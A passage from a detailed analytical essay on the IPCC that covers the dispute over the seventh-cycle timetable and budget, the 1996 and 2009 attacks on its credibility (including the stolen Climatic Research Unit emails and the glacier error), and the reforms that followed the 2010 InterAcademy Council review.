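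In Bangkok, both camps used the consensus rule to block a decision on the timetable. Skea had left the timetable off the provisional agenda because he saw no sign of flexibility, but Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China, Kenya and several others insisted on adding it. Many small island states were absent, and some delegations that attended had no mandate to negotiate. Later in the week, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya, China and Brazil supported a draft decision to set up a task group on the dates. Panama, Chile, Norway, the Cook Islands and several European countries blocked it. Skea then removed the task group from the text, and India, Libya and more than a dozen others blocked the new version. He closed the item without a decision. Canada's delegate complained that the plenary had heard "basically nothing" about the IPCC's scientific work.

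In Addis Ababa, Skea presented a paper with three possible schedules, and India objected that it was unfair to label them by the governments behind them. A negotiating group began work only on the second day. It produced seven schedules and cut them to four, which Bomzan lists. Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening, calling it a "profound disappointment".

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Ready before the November 2028 summit | Months from the start of the cycle to the last volume |
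|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three | 62 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two | 67 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One | 72 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three | 63 |

Option 1 uses the dates that the co-chairs proposed in Lima, and Option 3 follows submissions from India and Saudi Arabia. The camps are closer than the bitterness of the talks suggests. The stocktake's technical phase, when experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028, and only the physical science volume would be ready by then under any of the four options. The volumes on impacts and mitigation could at best inform the final phase, when governments negotiate what to conclude. The dispute is therefore about whether approved summaries of those two volumes will be available to ministers at the November summit. Option 2 would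 provide every summary except the one on mitigation, the volume that deals most directly with fossil fuels.

### The case for finishing in 2028

Supporters of the faster schedules cite the Paris Agreement, under which governments promised to use the best available science in the stocktake. When the first stocktake ended in 2023, governments formally invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the next one. Vanuatu argued in Lima that late reports would deprive countries of important evidence before major meetings. The Netherlands told the Bangkok session that an assessment delivered after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. South Korea, Panama and Bangladesh made similar arguments.

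Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the sixth assessment helped the first stocktake establish that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that many ways of cutting emissions were fairly cheap. He said this was partly because IPCC authors took part in the stocktake's workshops and could answer governments that misread the evidence. If the new volumes come late, he expects weaker sources to take their place.

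The faster camp also denies that its schedule is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the seventh cycle has fewer special reports than the sixth. Luxembourg argued that the fifth cycle was the fairer comparison because the pandemic had slowed the sixth. That comparison slightly helps the other side, since the fifth cycle took 72 months to reach its last main volume, as long as Option 3 would take and ten months longer than Option 1. The fast schedule does have a precedent in the fourth cycle, which took 61 months, although authors then had much less literature to read.

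Skea also had an argument from the IPCC's own rules, under which it should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings where possible. This answers the charge that any alignment with the stocktake is improper, but leaves open how much scientific or administrative strain the IPCC should accept to achieve it.

### The case for more time

At the Addis Ababa session, India said it wanted scientists from developing countries to participate meaningfully and research from those countries to be given proper weight. It described its concerns as "not mechanical or logistical". It also argued that the IPCC's purpose of providing rigorous information about global warming in general matters more than serving one diplomatic process.

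Kenya has made the most concrete argument about participation. Researchers in poorer countries often need longer to publish their work in journals, so an early cut-off date for literature excludes more of their research. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, said that the fast timetable left too little time for developing countries "to conduct research, publish their findings and have meaningful input". Kenya also wanted authors to have time to absorb comments, and it wanted governments not to have to review one volume straight after another.

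Saudi Arabia objected mostly to the workload for governments. Under the fast schedule, reviews would overlap, approval sessions would come close together, and officials would also have to attend UN climate meetings in the same months. Saudi Arabia accused the schedule's supporters of following "the political priorities of a select group". Russia wanted more time for authors to finish their drafts and for governments and experts to review them. It called Option 3 "ideal" and saw only a minimal risk that a longer schedule would lose authors or leave the literature out of date.

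India made another argument in Bangkok that supporters of alignment have not really answered. Rushing this assessment to meet the 2028 stocktake would solve the timing problem only once. Full assessments take longer than the five years between stocktakes, so the volumes of the next one could not be ready for the third stocktake in 2033. From 2017 the IPCC considered shortening its cycles to five years, lengthening them to ten with an update halfway, or keeping seven-year cycles and adding special reports for each stocktake, but the group studying these options deadlocked too.

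The replies to the participation argument are fairly strong. The co-chairs explained in Lima that they had made the reviews overlap so that experts could read two drafts side by side. Climate Analytics (2025) pointed out that over half of the authors now come from developing countries and economies in transition. Hungary told delegates in Bangkok that longer deadlines do not by themselves make the process more inclusive, and that uncertainty makes planning harder for everybody. But none of this helps Kenyan researchers whose papers miss the cut-off date. That problem is separate from the workload of ministries, and a few extra months would ease it.

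### Obstruction and honest objections

Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the opponents of the fast schedule resemble the group that has slowed talks on emission cuts in the UN climate negotiations. News.at's *Weltklimarat IPCC kann seine Arbeit zunächst fortsetzen* (2026) describes Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China as large producers of oil, gas or coal that have tried to delay the reports. After the Bangkok meeting, France expressed "deep concern" about attempts to slow the schedule arbitrarily.

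Economic interest explains Saudi Arabia's position better than Kenya's, since Kenya is not a major producer of fossil fuels. Not all of the poorest countries agree with their negotiating group's support for the fast schedule. In Bangkok, Tanzania wanted more attention to the limited capacity of developing countries. Burundi warned against underestimating the risks to scientific robustness, because vulnerable states may build their adaptation plans on these reports. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments on inclusion and diversity were legitimate. That seems right, because a slower schedule can suit both a government that wants to keep the mitigation volume away from the summit and one whose scientists need more time. Under the consensus rule, the first government can use the second's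 concerns as cover for its own objections.

Offering the objectors help that addresses their stated concerns without delaying the volumes, and seeing whether they accept it, could test their motives. In Lima, the co-chairs made a small offer of this kind, longer review periods, but it failed. Larger offers, such as money for extra reviewers in small ministries or a later literature deadline for under-represented regions, would more clearly distinguish objectors who want participation from those who want delay.

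The practical effect of missing the stocktake is also uncertain. Matti Goldberg of the Woodwell Climate Research Center thought even the fast schedule was already late, because delegations could refuse to consider a huge report that had only just come out. He still expected reports published in 2028 to put governments under much more pressure to agree on ambitious conclusions. De Pryck noted that governments could use other evidence, including the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the gap between pledges and goals, and that science does not translate directly into the outcome. If the IPCC reports miss the stocktake, ministers will still have plenty of information about mitigation in November 2028, but they will lack a summary that their own governments approved sentence by sentence a few weeks or months earlier, which would be much harder to dismiss.

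In early 2025 one scientist told Carbon Brief how difficult it would be to accept a nomination as an author without knowing when the heaviest work would fall. Drafting has gone ahead despite the dispute over the timetable. Skea said in April 2026 that the dispute had "not held up" the science, because the rival schedules were identical in their early stages. They begin to diverge in 2027, when the dates of author meetings and reviews depend on which schedule governments choose, so he wanted a decision by the end of 2026.

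### From the timetable to the budget

This divergence also led to a dispute over the budget, because a budget for 2027 has to cover particular meetings, and without a timetable nobody could be sure which ones. Saudi Arabia, which was itself helping to block the faster schedules, warned in Bangkok that putting off the timetable until October risked leaving the IPCC without an approved budget. In Addis Ababa governments agreed on neither the timetable nor the budget, so the IPCC had no approved budget beyond the end of December 2026.

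The IPCC also had a longer-running shortage of money, which approving a budget would not fix. Its trust fund depends on voluntary contributions, and it spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025. In Bangkok the secretariat projected that, on the current course, its cash would run out by the end of 2028. That would be shortly after the third volume under Option 1 or 4, and before it under Option 2 or 3. The synthesis report is due in 2029 under all four options. The US departure has made the shortfall harder to close.

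Sweden promised to raise its contribution by 150%, and South Korea to double its own. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the secretariat also modelled two levels of cuts, the more severe of which would put all meetings online and suspend many activities. Moving meetings online to save money reopens the dispute over participation. France wanted the IPCC to explore online meetings to reduce costs. In another debate, Saudi Arabia said that online participation cannot replace negotiating in person and suffers from unreliable connections, and Kenya thought virtual briefings would entrench inequity. Deadlock also costs money because it leads to longer and extra sessions.

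Scientists working on the new volumes warned about the funding crunch and the timetable in an open letter in November (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

On 4 December, less than four weeks before the old budget ran out, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March. Both results fit the incentives on each side. Everyone who wanted a report, fast or slow, needed the IPCC to have a budget, but the slower camp lost nothing by leaving the dates open. The deferral may even have settled part of the argument, since Addis Ababa was, according to Carbon Brief, the last plenary at which governments could have agreed on a schedule in time for the stocktake. The deferral also missed Skea's deadline. Authors may still be able to finish in 2028 if they keep working to the faster schedule, but governments have not given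 them a mandate to do so.

Skea welcomed the "constructive tone" of the talks and called them a sign of the IPCC's resilience. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told Le Figaro that the IPCC's press release was optimistic and even "misleading", because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". Early accounts support his caution. Robert McSweeney of Carbon Brief had heard that the decision allows work to go on up to the March session but postpones other important milestones in the cycle. That session, in Singapore, is also due to approve the special report on climate change and cities, so delegates will have to negotiate its summary line by line as well as argue about the dates of three other reports.

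## Attacking credibility: the 1995 charges and the 2009 leaked emails

Critics can make people doubt a report's findings without showing that they are wrong, by persuading people that its authors hid something. Critics of the IPCC tried this in 1996 and, on a much larger scale, in 2009. Both times they could quote real documents, and the authors needed several paragraphs to explain one damaging sentence.

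### Chapter 8 of the 1995 report

In November 1995, governments meeting in Madrid approved the best-known sentence of the IPCC's second assessment: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." Most of the evidence was in chapter 8 of Working Group I's volume. The chapter's lead author was Ben Santer, a climate scientist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

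Santer revised the chapter after the Madrid meeting in response to comments from governments and other reviewers, some of which had arrived shortly before or during the meeting. He deleted the concluding summary, because the other chapters did not have one, and removed or reworded several sentences about uncertainty. One of them had stated that no study had yet positively attributed any of the observed change to human causes. The rules required authors to take such comments from governments and reviewers into account, but did not make clear how late they could change a chapter.

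In the spring of 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied for oil, coal and car companies, accused Santer of removing statements of doubt from the chapter. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the accusation in The Wall Street Journal that June and called the changes a corruption of peer review. Seitz had not worked on the assessment. At one time he chaired the board of the Science & Environmental Policy Project, an advocacy group that disputes mainstream research on climate change, the ozone layer and second-hand smoke.

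Santer and about 40 other scientists replied in the same newspaper that he had followed the IPCC's procedures and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's leaders supported him. The reply answered the charge of dishonesty well, but the critics had found a real gap in the rules. Santer would have been much easier to defend if authors had been required, as they are now, to provide a written list of changes. Seitz's article did not show that the finding was wrong, and later assessments strengthened it.

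### The theft from the University of East Anglia

Santer's name came up again in 2009, when someone stole emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. The unit had only about 16 people, but it compiled one of the main records of land temperatures since 1850 and used tree rings to estimate earlier temperatures. On 17 November an anonymous visitor to The Air Vent, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science, announced the release of a "random selection" of the unit's files. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), the material came to 160 megabytes, with more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world had the story by 20 November, 17 days before the UN climate summit opened in Copenhagen.

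*The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) counted 1,073 main emails from between March 1996 and 12 November 2009. The emails and the other released documents together made up less than 0.3% of the files on the unit's back-up server. Seven people, including Santer, wrote 666 of the emails, and all seven had contributed to IPCC reports. Many of the messages were about those reports or about critics. Whoever released them probably chose them with some care, despite what the blog post claimed.

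Nobody has identified the thief. BBC News' *'ClimateGate'* reported that the Norfolk police concluded there had been several attacks over the internet between September and November 2009. The police closed the case in July 2012 because they had no realistic prospect of finding a culprit within the three-year limit for prosecution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police close the investigation into ClimateGate* adds that they ruled out an insider and had no evidence that a state or a company was responsible, though this does little to clear anyone, since they had no suspect. The thief held back a second batch of emails for two years, until November 2011, days before the next major climate summit, in Durban. This timing suggests that the aim was to influence the negotiations.

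At the opening of the Copenhagen summit, Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator argued that the emails had shaken trust in the science and called for an international investigation. The summit ended without a binding treaty, but the emails probably made little difference, because governments were already deeply divided over who should cut emissions and who should pay.

### Three messages in context

In the most famous email, sent on 16 November 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps" to several data series, in one case "to hide the decline". Many readers took this to mean that temperatures were falling and that Jones had covered it up.

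The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, not in measured temperatures. Researchers make these estimates from the width and density of the rings. In some northern forests, the estimates match thermometer readings well until about 1960, then fall while the readings rise. Scientists call this divergence, and they did not fully understand its cause. Jones was preparing a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years for the cover of a short annual WMO statement. He cut off a tree-ring series by his colleague Keith Briffa at 1960 and completed the line with thermometer readings. "Mike" was Michael Mann, an American climate scientist who had published a similar reconstruction in Nature in 1998. The graph of that reconstruction, a long, flat line with a sharp rise at the end, became known as the hockey stick.

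The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee accepted that "trick" meant a neat method, as did Lord Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank critical of climate policy. The committee also accepted that "hide the decline" was shorthand for leaving out data known to be wrong, because Jones and his colleagues had discussed the divergence openly in journals. But Russell and colleagues found the graph misleading because neither the picture nor its caption explained what Jones had done, though they did not object to cutting or joining data series as such.

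Russell's finding is the better one, because people who saw the cover could not be expected to know the journal articles. Lawson also raised the fair scientific question of whether trees that did not record the warming after 1960 might have missed earlier warm periods too. The IPCC's 2007 report was more open about this than the 1999 cover. It discussed this divergence and showed 12 reconstructions with their uncertainties in a graph that Russell and colleagues did not find misleading.

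Another email concerned the IPCC more directly. Jones and Kevin Trenberth were the two coordinating lead authors for the 2007 report's chapter on observed climate change. In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann that he and Trenberth would keep two papers out of the report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". One was by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, who argued that towns and economic growth around weather stations had distorted the temperature record. They estimated that removing this effect would reduce the warming trend over land from 0.27°C per decade to 0.11°C or less.

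The first two drafts of the chapter did not mention the paper. A reviewer, Vincent Gray, objected, and the chapter's authors rejected his comment. But the published chapter cites the paper and explains why they disagreed with it. Jones said he had written the email on the spur of the moment, that the team made such decisions together and that another author was responsible for that part of the chapter. Brian Hoskins, one of the chapter's review editors, confirmed that the team decided as a group.

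Russell and colleagues found no improper exclusion, though they allowed that the chapter's authors might have rejected the paper too easily. McKitrick's complaint was more specific. The chapter stated that his correlation between warming and economic development "ceases to be statistically significant" once atmospheric circulation is considered, and he alleged that the authors had no statistical test to support this. Russell and colleagues replied that the authors' physical argument was not invented, which is true but does not show that they had a test. Jones plainly wanted to keep the paper out and failed. Open review and a team of authors worked as safeguards, although the final wording may have been too confident.

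The most damaging message has received less attention than "hide the decline". On 29 May 2008 Jones asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged with Briffa about the IPCC's fourth assessment, and to get a colleague, Eugene Wahl, to do the same. Briffa, a lead author of the chapter on past climates, had sent Wahl reviewers' comments in confidence in 2006. The comments concerned the hockey stick debate, which involved Wahl's own work. Briffa wrote that he was worried about his own objectivity and wanted a second opinion. John Mitchell, a review editor for the chapter, thought this looked like an honest request for advice. But Briffa had stressed confidentiality three times, which suggested to Mitchell that Briffa knew the request might be improper.

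By May 2008 David Holland, a critic of the IPCC, had asked the university for Briffa's correspondence about the chapter under Britain's freedom of information law. Russell and colleagues described Jones's emails as "clear incitement" to delete, but reported no evidence that anyone had tried to delete material that had already been requested. That finding is hard to reconcile with the dates. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee printed a message of 9 May in which Jones passed on Holland's request and added, "We think we've found a way around this." He asked for the deletions 20 days later. This was the kind of conduct that the critics had alleged, though nothing in the exchange shows that the chapter was wrong.

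### What the inquiries examined

Three British inquiries reported within four months. The House of Commons committee looked mainly at access to data and information requests, and reported in March 2010. In April a panel under Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, reported on the unit's published research and found no "deliberate scientific malpractice", in the words of Dow Jones (2010). The longest inquiry, led by Muir Russell, a former university head, covered the scientists' conduct and ended in July. American inquiries, including those by Mann's university and the Environmental Protection Agency, found no fabrication either. The table gives the Russell team's conclusions on the main charges.

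| Charge against the unit | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| It withheld or altered temperature data | Rejected, because anyone could get the data from the original sources, but the unit should have published a list of the stations it used |
| It chose stations to exaggerate warming | No evidence of bias |
| It drew a misleading graph in 1999 | Upheld |
| It subverted peer review at journals | No evidence in the three cases examined |
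| It misused its members' positions in the IPCC | Rejected, because large teams wrote the chapters |
| It resisted information requests | Upheld, with signs that staff might have deleted emails to keep them from future requesters |

The best evidence that Jones and his colleagues had not invented the warming was that other research groups had found it too. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted that two American agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, had reached similar results with their own methods. Each agency used at least 7,200 weather stations, while the unit used 4,348. The three records shared many readings, so they were not completely independent, but two satellite records based on different data also agreed. To fake the trend, the unit would have needed help from several other organisations.

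The inquiries had faults that critics could point to. Montford's *Climategate Inquiries*, published by Lawson's foundation, argues that all three were hurried and that their members were chosen without enough care for balance. It also states that the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, let the unit suggest which of its own papers the Oxburgh panel should read. The university had set up two of the inquiries. Russell's team held no public hearings, although the MPs had urged it to, and interviewed hardly anyone from outside the university. The MPs heard oral evidence on only one day because an election was close.

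These are reasonable objections to the procedure, and the weak treatment of the deletion emails supports them. They weaken the conclusion on the temperature record much less, because outsiders could check it. Russell's team gave no opinion on whether the unit's science was right, so anyone who cites its review as proof of global warming is claiming too much.

### Information requests as a weapon and a right

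The unit's worst failing was its secrecy, but some of the people asking for its data also behaved badly. Russell and colleagues found that the university had logged only seven formal requests about the unit between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2009. It then received about 60 in five days in late July 2009. Most asked for confidentiality agreements with different groups of countries. One sender had forgotten to replace the template's instruction to insert "5 or so countries". The requests looked like an organised campaign to waste the small group's time.

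The Climatic Research Unit had helped to bring about the formal requests for its data. In 2007, one of the first people to make such a request asked for a list of the weather stations behind the temperature record. The university pointed him to two huge databases instead, promised the list only after an appeal, and took about six more months to send it. Phil Jones, the unit's director, had written in 2005 that he would rather delete the station file than give it to two of his critics. The Russell review also blamed the university's managers for leaving a junior official to argue with senior professors.

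No court decided whether anyone had broken the law. The deputy information commissioner said in January 2010 that the university had not handled Holland's requests as the law required, but prosecutors had only six months from an offence to act. Times Higher Education's *UEA broke FoI law* reported that the commissioner's office wanted Parliament to change this limit. The MPs found prima facie evidence of a breach, but criticised the office for saying more in public than it could support, since it had not completed an investigation.

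The attacks harmed the scientists even where they had done nothing wrong. Jones stepped aside as director during the Russell review. In April 2010 Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's attorney general, used a law against defrauding taxpayers to demand that Mann's former university hand over records about five of his grant applications. Cuccinelli presented no evidence of fraud, and the state's supreme court eventually ruled against him. Some of the damage to the IPCC may have come earlier. In August 2008 Jones told a colleague that Hoskins had withdrawn from the nominations to lead Working Group I, apparently to avoid the "hassle" of information requests. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, the IPCC lost a strong candidate for a senior post before the emails were stolen.

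### The glaciers and the year 2035

The IPCC soon had to explain a real mistake in its 2007 assessment. A paragraph on Himalayan glaciers in Working Group II's volume put the chance of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high". Many of these glaciers are far too thick to melt in under 30 years. The paragraph had nothing to do with the Climatic Research Unit and came from a different volume, but news of the mistake broke two months after the email leak, and the press treated the two stories as one.

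The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which was not based on peer-reviewed research (Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010)). It originated in an interview a scientist gave in 1999 (Vaughan's *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (2010)). A spoken guess thus reached an IPCC chapter through a magazine and a campaign group. The IPCC let authors use sources from outside the journals if they first checked the quality of each one. Nobody checked this source properly, and two rounds of review did not remove the claim.

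Some experts had already noticed the mistake. Hood (2010), in *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*, reported that Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist and IPCC author, said he had warned of it in 2006, before publication. In November 2009 India's environment ministry released a paper that disputed claims of rapid melting. Rajendra Pachauri, still the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC began to review the paragraph only in January 2010, after New Scientist had traced the date to its source.

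On 20 January the IPCC (2010) published a statement of regret, admitting "poorly substantiated estimates" and a failure to apply its own standards. But it did not mention the year 2035, say outright that the date was wrong or give a better estimate. About half of the statement correctly defended the assessment's general conclusion that glaciers were shrinking and that this threatened water supplies. The false date appeared in one paragraph of a 938-page volume and in its technical summary, but not in the summary for policymakers, which governments had approved. Even so, readers wanted to know what was wrong and how it had happened, and the IPCC told them only part of this, almost three years after publishing the assessment. Berini (2010), writing for Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate research, called the IPCC's response "far from exemplary".

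Critics then searched the report for more mistakes and found some, such as the statement that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26%. The larger one, which the IPCC got from a Dutch government agency, also included land at risk of flooding from rivers. A review for the Dutch government supported the 2007 report's main conclusions but, according to Dow Jones, criticized some of them for singling out the worst effects of climate change. This criticism was more serious than any one wrong number, because selecting bad news can mislead readers even when every statement is accurate. By then the UN and the IPCC had commissioned an outside review of the IPCC's procedures.

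### Effects on public trust

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared nationally representative surveys of American adults from 2008 and from the weeks after the emails appeared. The second survey, in December 2009 and January 2010, had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of three percentage points. The share who thought most scientists believed global warming was happening had fallen by 13 points, to 34%. The researchers concluded that the emails had significantly reduced both belief in global warming and trust in scientists. Trust fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

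Two surveys more than a year apart cannot show how much of the change came from an event in the last few weeks of that period. Leiserowitz and colleagues also considered the weak economy, a new president and Congress, falling media coverage and unusual winter weather. Much of the decline came before the theft became public. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, a month before the release. The emails may have added to the decline, but they cannot have started it. The survey is also weak evidence about the effect of the glacier error, which the IPCC admitted only on 20 January.

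Many Americans hear about the climate from television weather presenters. Maibach (2011) reported that the emails had undermined belief in global warming among presenters in the United States, and possibly their trust in climate scientists. Men were more likely than women to say that the story had made them doubt, whatever their politics. But these were self-reports, and presenters who already had doubts may have readily given the emails as the reason. The researchers thought that prior beliefs affected what presenters read and how they judged it, and claimed only that the emails had reduced confidence "at least temporarily".

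By the end of 2012 there was little sign of lasting damage to American opinion. In an Associated Press poll that December, 78% of Americans believed that temperatures were rising, and four in five expected climate change to become a serious problem for the country if nobody acted. Legal Planet (2012), a blog on environmental law, described this as a sharp increase, with the biggest change among the roughly 30% who had little trust in scientists on the environment. These are the people the emails should have affected most strongly and for longest. The poll's questions differed from those in earlier surveys, so the figures cannot show exactly how much belief had recovered. They also measure belief in warming rather than trust in the IPCC, and a person can accept that the world is getting warmer while still thinking badly of the people who write the reports.

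## The 2010 review of the IPCC and the reforms that followed

By early 2010 the stolen emails and the false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers had made the IPCC's working methods a public issue. On 10 March the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review. The council, an Amsterdam-based organisation of national science academies, wrote reports for international bodies. Over the next two years, governments used its advice to rewrite many of the IPCC's rules. They accepted most of the proposals on how scientists write and correct reports, but refused to bring outsiders into the leadership or to create a powerful new chief executive.

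### A review of procedures

The InterAcademy Council appointed 12 people from ten countries in May 2010, under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. The group included the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe and the atmospheric chemist Mario Molina, but most members worked in other fields. In less than four months, they met three times, questioned IPCC and UN officials in sessions broadcast online, sent small teams to Brazil, China, the United States and the IPCC's office in Geneva, and posted a questionnaire that anyone could answer. More than 400 people contributed. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) lists Robert Watson and Ben Santer, both targets of earlier attacks, among the contributors, along with critics such as John Christy.

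The UN Environment Programme paid for most of the review under a $950,000 contract, and the WMO and seven governments added money. The terms gave the sponsors and the IPCC no control over the review. Twelve outside experts checked the draft, though one of them, Brian Hoskins, had been a review editor, one of the roles under review, for the 2007 assessment. Even so, Shapiro's group took evidence from the IPCC's critics in a way that the Russell inquiry into the emails had not.

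Shapiro's group judged the assessment process "successful overall" but found that the IPCC's management had not kept up with its growth. The number of relevant publications had risen from about 5,000 in 1991–95 to about 19,000 in 2001–05. Between the first and fourth assessments, the number of authors tripled and the reports became four times as long. Drafts of the fourth assessment received about 90,000 review comments, too many for authors to answer carefully. Yet the IPCC still relied on an annual plenary, a Bureau that seldom met and a secretariat of ten people.

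The group also criticised the content of Working Group II's summary for policymakers, which assigned high confidence to some statements with little evidence behind them and to others too vague to refute easily. The group described the IPCC's response to errors as slow and inadequate, and warned that leaders who seemed to advocate particular policies could only damage its credibility.

The review did not cover climate science or whether the reports had represented it correctly. Pachauri acknowledged this at the press conference on 30 August, according to IISD (2010). Achim Steiner, who headed the UN Environment Programme, was less careful. UN News' *UN-backed climate body says independent review will strengthen its work* reports him as saying that the review reaffirmed the validity of the IPCC's work. The review was a study of procedures, so it could not show whether the IPCC's findings were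 right or wrong.

### What governments accepted and refused

Governments began with the easier proposals at a plenary in Busan, South Korea, in October 2010, and gave the rest to four task groups. The UK government's *UK response to the recommendations of the Inter-Academy Council review* (2010) had asked for government representatives to run the discussion instead of the IPCC's leaders, so that nobody with a personal interest in the outcome would be in charge. Officials from Britain and Saudi Arabia led the group on management. Governments made the main decisions in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011) gives many of the reasons. In June 2012 the IPCC (2012) announced that it had completed the process.

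| Recommendation | Outcome | What governments decided, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Executive committee with three independent members | Changed | They created it with 13 elected IPCC leaders and no outsiders, after arguing over how much power it should take from the plenary and the Bureau |
| Elected executive director | Refused | They kept an appointed head of secretariat, because an elected one "did not fit within the UN context" |
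| One-assessment terms for the chair and co-chairs | Adopted with an exception | They included the vice-chairs but may allow individuals a second term; some governments worried about losing experience |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted | They agreed on the policy in May 2011 and on procedures that November |
| Stronger review editors | Adopted as guidance | They issued a guidance note and asked for another, leaving any change to the rules for later |
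| Detailed replies only to the most important review comments | Agreed in principle | They left the method to the same guidance |
| Written proof that authors had considered the full range of views | Changed | They required authors to consider the range, but not to document that they had |
| Stricter rules for unpublished sources | Partly adopted | They listed unacceptable sources but refused to flag the rest in the text, because the line between peer-reviewed and other work is blurred |
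| Consistent language on uncertainty | Adopted | They endorsed one guidance note for all three working groups |
| Communications plan | Adopted | They agreed on guidance in 2011 and a full strategy in 2012, with rules on spokespeople and rapid responses |

Of the reforms, the executive committee differed most from what Shapiro's group had proposed. The group had recommended including people from universities, campaign groups or business who had no connection to the IPCC, to make the committee more credible and independent. The IPCC's leaders already met informally as an "E-team", and Britain had suggested formalising this arrangement until outsiders could join. Governments in effect made it permanent. The committee handles urgent business between plenaries, coordinates the working groups and oversees the correction of errors (IPCC 2011). It normally decides by consensus, but on particularly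 urgent matters the chair can settle a disagreement and report the decision to the plenary.

The IPCC had a practical reason to refuse an executive director, since the two UN agencies that founded the panel employ the secretariat's professional staff. But the refusal left the IPCC without the senior scientist who, in the reviewers' plan, would run daily business and speak with the chair's authority. The plan also called for governments to elect the director, which would have given them another senior post to fight over, as they had fought over the chair in 2002. Appointing a director with the same powers would have addressed both concerns better.

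Some readers took the proposal to limit terms of office as a judgment on Pachauri. Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel* suggested that he might lose his job. He stayed, because governments had re-elected him in 2008 and applied the limit only from the next election. The IPCC's 2012 announcement mentioned the limit but not the exception, which made the reform sound stricter than it was.

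Under the new rules on sources in the IPCC (2011) decisions on procedures, authors are to give priority to peer-reviewed work and check the quality of everything else. The rules exclude blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications, and treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid, but still allow reports by governments, companies and other organisations. An author could therefore cite a campaign group's report on glaciers again after checking it, a step the earlier rules had also required. Delegates decided against a flag in the text that would have warned readers when a claim rested on such a source. Their objection was fair, because the same flag would have appeared beside reports by the World Bank or the International Energy Agency, but they gave up the one safeguard that would have worked even when authors were careless.

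### How the IPCC corrects an error

Governments adopted an error protocol in May 2011 and amended it two years later. It covers only mistakes of fact or accuracy that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to add newer research or to reopen a difference of opinion. The version published by the IPCC (2013) sets out these steps for an alleged error in a chapter:

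1. Anyone can email the claim to the secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the current co-chairs of the relevant working group.
2. The co-chairs and the working group's other Bureau members decide whether to act. If they all agree that there is nothing to correct, the case ends. If even one of them disagrees, the co-chairs consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors.
3. If the authors accept that they made an error, they write a correction for the working group's Bureau members to approve. When the subject is beyond their expertise, a team with at least two outside experts has two months to propose the wording. Staff handle typing errors.
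4. If the authors deny the error, the co-chairs have two months to appoint a small group, normally two Bureau members and an author of the current assessment. It has two months to give its view.
5. If that group finds an error and the authors still disagree, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint at least three experts who had no senior role in either the old assessment or the current one. They also have two months.
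6. If the independent experts find an error and the two sides still cannot agree, the chair signs and publishes a "Contested Erratum", which states the claim and explains that the next assessment will have to resolve it.

A correction to a summary for policymakers also needs the approval of governments, who may leave it to the executive committee.

The protocol's one clear strength is that authors cannot suppress a complaint that outside experts support. Its deadlines are long for a public controversy. A fully disputed claim could take eight months from step 4 to the end of step 5, and the first decision has no deadline. The public also sees only part of the process, because the IPCC tracks claims on a protected website and explanations of published corrections are optional (IPCC, 2024). The protocol could not have helped with Georg Kaser's warning about the glaciers, which he gave before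 publication. At that stage, the response to a warning depends on authors and review editors, whose role governments strengthened mainly through guidance.

### The charges against Pachauri

While chairing the IPCC, Pachauri ran TERI, the Indian research institute, and advised banks and companies with an interest in climate policy. From December 2009, newspapers and bloggers alleged that he was profiting from these connections. In *NAS on COI* (2010), Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC, compared the case with the conflict-of-interest standards of the US National Academy of Sciences. He thought it "pretty obvious" whether Pachauri would have had a conflict under them.

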